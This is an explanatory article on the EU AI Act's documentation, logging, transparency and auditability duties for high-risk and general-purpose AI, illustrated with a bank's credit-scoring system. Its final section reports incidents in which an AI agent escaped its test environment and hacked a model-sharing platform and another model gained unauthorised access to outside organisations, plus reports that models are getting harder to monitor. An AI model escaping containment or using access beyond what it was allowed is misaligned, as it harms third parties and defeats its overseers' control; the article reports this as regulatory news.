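# Transparency, documentation and auditability requirements for deployed AI models, and how traceability and explainability scores are matched to them

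## What do transparency, documentation, traceability, explainability and auditability mean?

Transparency, documentation, traceability, explainability and auditability are properties that legislators, regulators and standards bodies require of artificial intelligence (AI) systems so that people other than the maker can find out how a system works and check what it does. The requirements are strictest where an output can change someone's life, as in hiring, medicine or lending. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, places the most extensive duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies those duties to credit scoring and other listed uses from 2 December 2027.

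People often use these five terms as if they meant much the same thing. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) criticize this habit in *Can AI be Auditable?* for transparency, explainability and auditability. The differences are easier to see in a concrete example than in definitions.

### A refused loan

A bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. The system calculates a score from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the bank refuses a loan to anyone who scores below a threshold. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) gives credit scoring that could deny loans as one of its examples of high-risk use. When the bank refuses one applicant, the decision raises five different questions.

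Verma and colleagues define **transparency** as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and context of use. The recipient matters as much as the content. The software company might give the bank its error rates, a regulator much more, and the applicant nothing. The EU requires disclosure to the buyer because some systems are opaque and complex, and the organisations that use them need help to meet their own duties (*Recital 72*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

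**Documentation** is what someone has written down about a model. The software company may keep detailed records of the model's design, training data and known weaknesses but show them to nobody. It may also publish a polished summary with very little documentation behind it. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers tend to regard records of training and testing data as time-consuming and optional, partly because many work on several projects at once.

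**Traceability** is the ability to reconstruct how a decision was made. Suppose the applicant complains eight months later, after the company has updated the model twice. To reconstruct the refusal, the bank needs the input values, the model version, the score and the threshold used that day. A log, which is a record of events that the system makes automatically as it runs, can supply most of this. Traceability also covers the data used to train that version and the developers' reasons for labelling the data as they did.

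**Explainability** means that someone can give the reasons for what a model does, in a form the recipient can use. For example, an applicant can dispute or act on the reason "Your debt repayments take up 60 per cent of your income". *Explainable AI* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates global explanations, which describe a model's overall logic, from local ones, which account for a single output and are what the applicant needs. Many researchers also distinguish interpretable models, which people can understand because of how they are designed, from explainable ones, which need a separate technique to account for their results. *Explainable AI* describes this distinction but drops it for the purposes of its survey, which suggests how loosely the field uses the terms.

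**Auditability** is the set of conditions that let an outsider check a system against evidence, including documentation, traceable data and access to logs, according to Verma and colleagues. They also include the related idea of "reviewability", which legal and computing scholars use for record-keeping thorough enough to show whether a system complied with the law in its actual setting. Accountability is a separate concept that concerns who answers for the refusal. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues place it after the audit and treat it as liability for decisions based on the system's output.

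### Where the grouping comes from

The usual arrangement of these terms comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts whom the European Commission brought together in 2018. The group's guidelines, which the Commission summarises in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency (the fourth) and accountability (the seventh). After a pilot that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies, the group turned the requirements into a questionnaire for organisations to assess their own systems, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

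The list divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication, which means being open about a system's limits. Auditability falls under accountability, alongside risk management. Documentation has no separate heading and is included as a means to traceability. EU legislators kept much of this scheme. *Transparency Obligations*, a commentary on the AI Act, quotes the Act's Recital 27, under which transparency means developing and using AI systems in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability". It also means telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, telling the system's users what it can and cannot do, and informing those affected of their rights.

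The 2020 list has six fairly concrete questions on traceability, such as whether the organisation can trace which data, and which model or rules, led to a given decision. The two on explainability are whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to "the users", and whether it keeps surveying users to see if they understand. The list's glossary defines a user as someone who uses, supports or maintains the product, and calls a person affected by it a "subject". A bank could therefore answer yes to both explainability questions by training its loan officers and surveying them every quarter, without ever giving a refused applicant a reason. The introduction to the questions calls for explanation to those "directly and indirectly affected", so the group's aim was wider than its questions. The group expressly declined to guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven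 requirements.

### How the properties come apart

A system can be fully logged and still unexplainable. If the credit model is a large neural network that combines hundreds of variables, the bank can store every input, score and model version, and reproduce the applicant's score, but still have no usable account of why the model produced it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI accepted that an explanation of a particular output "is not always possible", and proposed that traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities might then be needed instead. It called these "other explainability measures", which overstates what they provide. A log can usefully show the applicant that the bank used the wrong income figure, but it doesn't explain the score if all the figures were right.

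A system can also be explainable without being traceable. Many lenders have long used scorecards, simple tables that anyone can follow, which award points for each fact about an applicant. If a bank overwrites its input data every night, it can still explain how its scorecard works, but it can't show which facts it used to score a particular applicant in March.

A system can also be transparent without being interpretable, as Long and colleagues note. The company could publish every numerical parameter of a neural network, and the applicant would still not understand the network's outputs.

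Good documentation can also be confidential. In the Expert Group's view, this need not rule out an audit, since an auditable system does not require a company to make its business model and intellectual property openly available. Some of the law works this way. The legal article *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) examines "qualified transparency", which means disclosure to oversight bodies rather than the public. The software company might have to show its file to a regulator but not to the applicant. If the regulator cannot see the file either, the system is documented but, for most purposes, unauditable.

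Outsiders can sometimes examine a system that its maker has kept closed. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people in one Florida county with their later criminal records and reported racial bias. The tool's maker disputed the analysis. ProPublica could test outcomes without the model because it could get both sets of data from public records, but it could not have checked a claim about how the maker built the tool. Verma and colleagues therefore define auditability so that it does not depend on a system being transparent or explainable, though they hold that both make an audit far more effective.

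Who conducts the audit also matters. The software company's own audit team could read the code, data and logs, and would probably see more than an outside auditor. But Verma and colleagues find that the public and other outside parties do not regard internal audits as independent, in part because companies rarely share the results. External auditors, including accounting firms, researchers, civil society groups and official assessment bodies, have more credibility, but how much they can establish depends on what the company lets them see.

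### Who is who

The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the AI Act's names for the parties. The software company is the **provider** because it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. The bank is the **deployer** because it uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. If the bank had built the system itself and put it to use under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer, with the duties of each. The **market surveillance authority** is the national body that enforces the rules on products. A **notified body** is an organisation officially designated to assess, as a third party, whether systems conform to the Act.

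The remaining party is the applicant, the **affected person**. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines 68 terms but not this one, although the phrase appears in its definition of AI literacy. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in the definitions, including importers, distributors and the EU representatives of foreign providers. All six are on the supplying or using side, so most of the Act's documents pass between companies and authorities.

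### The documents

Four kinds of document come up constantly, and a fifth matters a good deal to the bank.

| Document | What it describes | Who writes it | Usual reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model: purpose, data, performance, limits | Developer | The public, other developers |
| Datasheet | One dataset: origin, contents, collection, suitable uses | Whoever compiled the data | People who train or test models on it |
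| System card | A whole product, including its safeguards and safety tests | Developer | The public, researchers |
| Technical documentation | Design, data, testing and risks, in detail | Provider | Authorities and assessment bodies |
| Instructions for use | Intended purpose and proper use | Provider | Deployer |

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. Timnit Gebru and colleagues adapted datasheets from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics. Large AI developers publish system cards when they release new models. All three grew out of research and company practice, so their contents vary between companies, and a model card may be one page long or dozens. Technical documentation and instructions for use are terms of the AI Act, which prescribes their contents. In the loan case, the bank reads the instructions for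 use and the authority can request the technical documentation. The applicant will probably see neither, but may find a model card if the company has chosen to publish one.

### Law, standards and voluntary frameworks

The force of a requirement to produce such documents can vary greatly with its source. The AI Act is binding law, and a provider that breaks it risks a fine. But its duties are broad, and a law can require logging without specifying which events a credit-scoring system should record or in what format.

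**Harmonised standards** provide that detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard for a given set of legal duties. It reviews the published standard and, if it finds that the text reflects the law, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Citation creates a **presumption of conformity** for systems that follow the standard. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden of proof shifts to public authorities, which must show that such a system falls short of the law. A provider can comply in some other way, but it then has to demonstrate compliance itself.

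Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard in support of the Act, which covers a provider's quality management system, meaning the internal procedures it uses to keep its work in line with the rules. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The software company can rely on it for its procedures, but not to show that the credit system's logs are adequate or that the bank received enough information, since the Commission requested separate standards on logging and on information for users.

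A **certifiable standard** lets an independent certifier examine an organisation and certify that it meets the standard. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate may reassure the bank when it chooses a supplier, but it gives no presumption of conformity under the Act. The European Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard.

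**Voluntary frameworks**, such as the 2020 assessment list and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, carry the least legal force. An organisation can adopt either in whole or in part, and nobody certifies the result, but a customer can make a framework binding by writing it into a contract.

### Indicators and indices

To score any of these properties, an assessor chooses indicators and combines them into an index. An **indicator** is one item that someone can check or measure, such as whether the technical documentation names the sources of the training data. An **index** combines several indicators by a stated rule, commonly the weighted average $S = \sum w_i x_i / \sum w_i$, where $x_i$ is the result on indicator $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the weight the index's designer gives it. If the software company satisfies nine of ten equally weighted indicators,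 it scores 0.9, whether the missing item is a contact address or the entire record of testing. Using that score as evidence about a legal duty also requires a **mapping**, which links the indicator or index to a particular provision and states what it is evidence of.

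## What must providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU document and log?

A mapping of this kind would mostly link documentation and traceability to Articles 11 to 26 of the AI Act. These provisions do not yet bind the software company in the loan example, because credit scoring is listed in the Act's Annex III and the duties for Annex III uses start in December 2027. From then on, the company must keep a technical file for the authorities, build a system that can log events, give the bank instructions and follow written procedures. The bank must keep fewer records, mainly logs.

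### Technical documentation

The company has to write the technical documentation before it puts the system on the market, and keep it up to date afterwards. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the file must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also give national authorities and notified bodies enough information to assess this for themselves. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out nine items as the minimum contents. For the credit system, they might look like this:

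| Annex IV item | What the software company might write |
|---|---|
| 1. General description, including purpose, version, hardware and user interface | The system scores applicants for consumer loans; how version 3 differs from version 2 |
| 2. Design, development, data and testing | Why the company chose a neural network over a scorecard; where the loan histories came from; test reports |
| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control, including limits and foreseeable risks | How accurate the score is for applicants under 25, or for people with short credit histories |
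| 4. Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why the company counts good borrowers wrongly scored as bad, and not just total errors |
| 5. Risk management system | How the company finds and reduces the risk of discrimination |
| 6. Changes over the system's lifecycle | What each model update altered |
| 7. Harmonised standards applied, or other solutions | The standard on quality management; the company's own approach to logging |
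| 8. EU declaration of conformity | The company's formal statement that the system complies |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | A plan for comparing predicted defaults with actual ones |

Item 2 is by far the longest, with eight sub-items. The provider must give the reasons and assumptions behind its main design choices, state what the system is meant to optimise for, and record any trade-offs it made to comply with the Act. Where relevant, it must include datasheets on the training data, covering its origin, selection, labelling and cleaning. The people responsible for testing must date and sign the test reports.

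An examiner should be able to tell from the file's account of data selection whether the company trained its model only on people who had received loans. This is a common weakness in credit scoring, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

Annex IV sets no minimum performance standard. A provider must state how accurate its system is, but even a poor figure meets this requirement. Article 15 separately requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Several items in Annex IV apply only "where relevant" or "where applicable", so a missing item is not always a breach.

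A system may go on sale before anyone outside the company has read its file. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body. The provider of a credit-scoring system, for example, does its own assessment, and the first outside reader may be an authority that asks for the file after a complaint.

The company may need other firms' help to complete the documentation. If it builds on a model it bought from a supplier, the European Union's 2026 amendment requires a written agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access the company needs. If the bank later puts its own name on the credit system or substantially modifies it, the bank becomes the provider. The software company must then give the bank enough technical documentation to assess compliance, and tell it about known limitations and failure modes.

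### Automatic logs

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use.

The Article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. These logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The Article has no such list for credit scoring. In a guide for engineers, aai-institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

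The company therefore has to decide whether to log each applicant's income and debts or only the time and the score. The shorter log would be hard to defend, since no one could use it to detect a run of wrong inputs, but Article 12 does not expressly rule it out. It also does not expressly require the company to log the model version. The suggestions from aai-institute go further than the legal text and include a unique identifier for each dataset and training run, so that engineers can trace a model back to its training data.

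Part of the refusal may be missing from the AI system's log, because the bank may apply its threshold in separate lending software, which Article 12 probably doesn't cover.

### Instructions for use and quality management

The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the bank's instructions for use must contain:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, including, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups and the input data it needs;
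- any changes to the system that the provider had already planned when it first assessed conformity;
- the measures for human oversight, including technical help with interpreting outputs;
- the computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance the system needs;
- where relevant, how the bank can collect, store and interpret the logs.

Much of this repeats Annex IV in shorter form. The bank gets the accuracy figure without the test reports behind it, and may get some information about the training data without the company's reasons for choosing it. The company must also describe the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output "where applicable", meaning if the system has them. The wider duty to make outputs interpretable comes from another paragraph of the Article.

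The last item matters most for traceability. A bank may hold a complete record of a refusal but be unable to use it if it doesn't know how to export the logs or what the fields mean.

Article 17 requires a company-wide quality management system in addition to the technical file for each AI system. It consists of written policies, procedures and instructions on thirteen subjects, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and the responsibilities of management and staff. An auditor could use these documents to check whether the company follows its own procedure for approving a model update. A bank that builds its own credit system is treated as meeting most of this duty if it complies with the governance rules in financial services law, but risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting remain separate duties.

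### How long the records last

*Article 18* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by notified bodies for ten years after the system goes on the market. Each member state must decide how authorities will still get these documents if the provider goes bankrupt or closes during that period.

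Article 19, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces in full, covers logs separately from that list. It requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers. Either the software company or the bank probably holds the logs, depending on whose servers run the system.

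In the loan example, the applicant complains eight months after the refusal. Under the general rule, both companies could have deleted the logs two months earlier. An investigator could still learn from the technical file how each version of the model worked and how well it performed in tests. But the file has no record of the individual applicant, so the investigator couldn't tell from it whether someone had typed in the wrong income.

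The Act requires financial institutions to keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law, so for the bank, the retention periods in that law matter more than the six-month minimum. An employer that uses a hiring system has no such rule. A rejected candidate who complains in the eighth month could find that the employer no longer has a log of the decision, even though the provider still has the design documents it keeps for ten years.

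Six months is also only the minimum. In many countries, people can bring discrimination claims much later than that, so a provider could reasonably conclude that an "appropriate" period for credit scoring or hiring is longer. But data protection law limits how long an organisation may keep personal data, and Article 19 allows that law to override the six-month minimum.

### Registration and fines

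The company must register itself and the credit system in an EU database before selling the system, under Article 49. The Commission runs the database under Article 71, and most of it is open to the public. The entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of the data it uses and its operating logic, the countries where it is on sale, and the instructions for use. An applicant who knows the product's name could therefore read the instructions the company wrote for the bank. But the applicant may not know the name, because private banks, unlike public authorities, do not have to register their use of such systems.

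Article 6(3) exempts a system with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work, but the provider must still register it in the database. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission proposed abolishing this requirement. Parliament and the Council kept it but deleted two entries from the form, the summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and the list of countries. The public can still see which condition a provider relies on but no longer its reasoning, which the provider must document and show to authorities on request. The credit company cannot use the exemption because its system profiles people, which always makes a system with a listed use high-risk.

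Breaches of most of these duties carry a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Giving authorities misleading information carries a fine of up to EUR 7.5 million or 1 per cent. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A software company with a turnover of EUR 20 million could thus be fined at most EUR 600,000 for failing to keep its logs.

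### When the duties apply

Many people still believe that the high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026. That was the plan. EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) gives the original timetable, with August 2026 as the general date and August 2027 for some of the rules. But the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those dates, and postponed the duties:

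| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, still gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. Most of the other rules took effect then, but the high-risk duties have new dates, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* now shows above the text of the logging rule.

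The registration requirement in Article 49 has formally applied since August 2026, because the regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and Article 49 is in Section 5. But Section 1 contains the rule that makes a system high-risk, so providers probably have nothing to register until December 2027.

Under the amended Article 111, a system on the market before that date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals (the explanatory preamble), putting one unit on the market is enough to cover all later units of the same type and model. The software company could therefore sell its system to a single bank in November 2027 and go on selling it to others for years without an Annex IV file, as long as it did not significantly change the design. That might be difficult with a credit model,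 which lenders need to update as the economy changes. It is unclear from the amendment whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

### What else the amendment changed

The other changes mostly help smaller firms. Small and medium-sized enterprises could already provide the Annex IV information in simplified form. The amendment extends this to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count as medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees. Both groups must use a form that the Commission has to draw up, and notified bodies must accept it. All nine items still apply, so how much this saves firms will depend on how much detail the form requires.

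Small mid-caps are also subject to the lower of the two fine ceilings. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of EUR 100 million, this reduces the maximum fine for breaching the record-keeping duties from EUR 15 million to EUR 3 million.

The original Act let only microenterprises comply with some elements of quality management in a simplified way. All small and medium-sized enterprises can now do so, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises, which excludes a start-up that belongs to a large group. The Commission can no longer impose a standard template for the monitoring plan in item 9. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the credit company needs its plan.

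The amendment made a larger change for machinery, removing it from the part of the Act that applies directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, including ones on documentation and logs, to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028.

### The argument over cost and delay

In the recitals, the legislators attributed the postponement mainly to delays in the technical standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. They said that keeping the original date would therefore have risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". The European Parliament's timeline shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only the quality management standard had been published by October 2026. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, puts more weight on the delays in member states. She argues that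 the Act can legally apply without the standards, because they are voluntary, but that it needs a working enforcement structure in each country.

The amending regulation contains no cost figures, which is surprising given the reform's justification. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a saving of EUR 5 billion by 2029, but this is for the Commission's whole package of November 2025, which also covers data protection, cookies and the Data Act. Morrison Foerster cites a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent for all businesses and 35 per cent for smaller ones.

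In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about EUR 6,000 to 7,000 for an average high-risk system worth EUR 170,000, and verification another EUR 3,000 to 7,500. Together these costs come to 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The estimate covers all the requirements for high-risk systems, not only the records, and it predates three years of negotiation over the text.

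Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the reform too slow and digital-rights groups think it goes too far. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's main problems are in its design and that later deadlines do not fix them. A provider that could not comply in 2026 because a standard did not exist may still be waiting for it in December 2027. Raposo doubts that a single standard can work across fields as different as healthcare, law enforcement and education, and she thinks uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it.

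Some of her examples have little bearing on the credit company. She criticises the shortage of notified bodies, which the company doesn't need, and the computing threshold for general-purpose models. But her central point fits the logging duty well. The amendment did not change Article 12, so engineers have no more guidance from the Act on what to log than they had in 2024. The duty will start on its fixed date whether or not a logging standard is ready. Her argument is weaker for technical documentation, because a company doesn't need a standard to record where it got its data or to keep its test reports.

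The case for record-keeping is strong, and Raposo does not object to it as such. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives as the basic reason that people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a result, which makes it hard to judge whether the system has treated someone unfairly. Recital 71, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, adds that authorities need the records to assess compliance and that the records help with monitoring after sale.

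*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. Without a record, neither the driver nor a safety representative can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, and the driver may get the blame. Ståhl and Romani's immediate worry is about machinery, where workers must wait for the Commission to write the new requirements.

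In *The Digital Omnibus*, Simon warned that the original proposal put "hard-won transparency rules" in jeopardy. The final text weakens record-keeping less than that warning suggested, since it keeps registration and every item in Annex IV. Delaying the requirements probably does more harm, especially for logs. In 2028, a company can still document why it chose its training data in 2026, though less reliably than at the time. But it may be unable to recover the inputs to a 2026 loan refusal if its system did not log them.

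## What must developers of general-purpose models disclose, and to whom?

Developers of general-purpose models got no comparable delay. Their documentation duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. In the loan example, the software company might license a large language model to read applicants' bank statements and pass the results to its credit system. That model's developer would then owe documents to the software company, the authorities and the public.

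Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total is a rough measure of a model's size and cost. Further duties apply to models with **systemic risk**, meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* gives the threshold for these as 10^25 FLOP.

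### The four duties

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires each provider to:

- write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and supply it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give information about the model to firms that build on it, which the Act calls downstream providers;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' opt-outs;
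- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

Only the last of these is a duty to publish.

Two annexes set the minimum contents of the first two documents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists what the authorities can ask for, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how it was selected, and the computing power and energy used. Developers must provide all of this only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small developer can write less.

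The list for downstream providers, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, is shorter. It leaves out design reasoning, computing power, energy and bias, and adds practical details such as the maximum input length. But under Article 53, the information must also give the software company a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act.

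### Who sees which item

The Commission published a voluntary code for these providers in July 2025, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which turns the two annexes into a list of items with three tick boxes beside each, one for each type of recipient. Signatories commit to recording the information but "may choose" whether to use the form itself, as Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* points out. These are some of its items:

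| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of training data and where they came from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider cleaned and filtered the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range only | Range only |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
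| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for key design choices in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

The differences in precision are deliberate. If a model has 72 billion parameters, the AI Office can learn that number, while the software company learns only that it lies between 50 and 100 billion. Annex XII requires that downstream providers receive the "number of parameters", so the form arguably gives them less than the law requires, though the difference would hardly matter to the credit company.

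The company must check its own system for discrimination, which could arise if the language model misreads the bank statements of people with foreign names. Yet the form doesn't entitle the company to know what the model's developer did to detect bias in the training data. The company could argue that Article 53's test of purpose entitles it to this information anyway, since a voluntary code can't narrow the Act, but it would be safer to require the information in the contract.

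Providers must give downstream firms the required information without being asked, but authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary. A national authority must go through the AI Office to get a model's documentation. If it were investigating the refused loan, it could demand the software company's Annex IV file directly, but the AI Office would have to request the language model's documentation.

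The form is also rather short, with recommended word counts that add up to about 3,000. Of these, 200 are for how and why the provider made its key design choices in training. An examiner could use that to decide what to ask about next, but it is probably not enough to judge whether a choice was sound.

### The public summary of training content

The form has no column for the public. The main document for the public is the training-content summary. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the AI Office's template for this summary as a common minimum. The template requires less detail about licensed data than about other sources. Providers must post the summary on their website and wherever else they publicly distribute the model, by the time the model goes on the EU market. The Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

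Under the template, developers list the top 10 per cent of internet domains from which they collected text, ranked by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small firms. A large newspaper's domain will probably appear on such a list, but a local paper's may not, even if the developer used its articles. A provider that lacks some of the information must say so and justify the gap, according to AI Office guidance quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

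Compliance has been poor. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published in August 2026, reports that many developers had supplied only cursory information or none. Some of the missing summaries may be for older models whose deadline has not yet passed.

### Open-source models

Article 53 exempts providers of some open-source models from the first two duties, the technical documentation and the information for downstream firms. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory, and the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

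The exemption makes sense for much of Annex XII, because a company that can download a model can test it directly. It is harder to justify for Annex XI, because published parameters don't show how the developer selected its data, what it did about bias or why it chose its training methods. The Act doesn't require anyone to record this information for an exempt model, and the training-content summary covers only a small part of it.

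### Extra reports for systemic risk

Providers of models with systemic risk must add to the technical documentation a detailed account of how they evaluated the model, with the results. Where applicable, they must also describe the measures they took for adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and how the software components fit together. These providers must also notify the Commission that they have such a model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

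Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories also send the AI Office a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit systemic risks, and a report on each model. These documents are confidential by default, and signatories publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Who signed the Code

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. An encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also lists Anthropic as a signatory and notes that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed as of January 2026.

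Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. xAI must do this for documentation and copyright. Signing offers less protection than following a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament's timeline notes that the Commission presents the Code as comparable to such standards, but that only a standard can create a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

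*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the Code's signatories slightly higher scores than other companies. It is hard to tell whether the Code made them more open, because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand documents, obtain access to models to test them, and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also impose fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, the same maximum that large providers of high-risk systems face. National authorities have no such role, because the AI Office has "sole authority" over these rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

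The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The software company could use the channel for downstream providers if its supplier withheld the Annex XII information.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about:

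- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The AI Office separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the office had contacted developers who had not published a training-content summary or had ignored informal questions. If a company doesn't answer a formal request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for failing to respond.

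In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office sent both companies requests after it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November the Commission asked further questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They cover the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

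The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to a model that escapes during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could therefore argue that it owed no documents on a model it had not yet released. Although it does not settle whether the Act covers unreleased models, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

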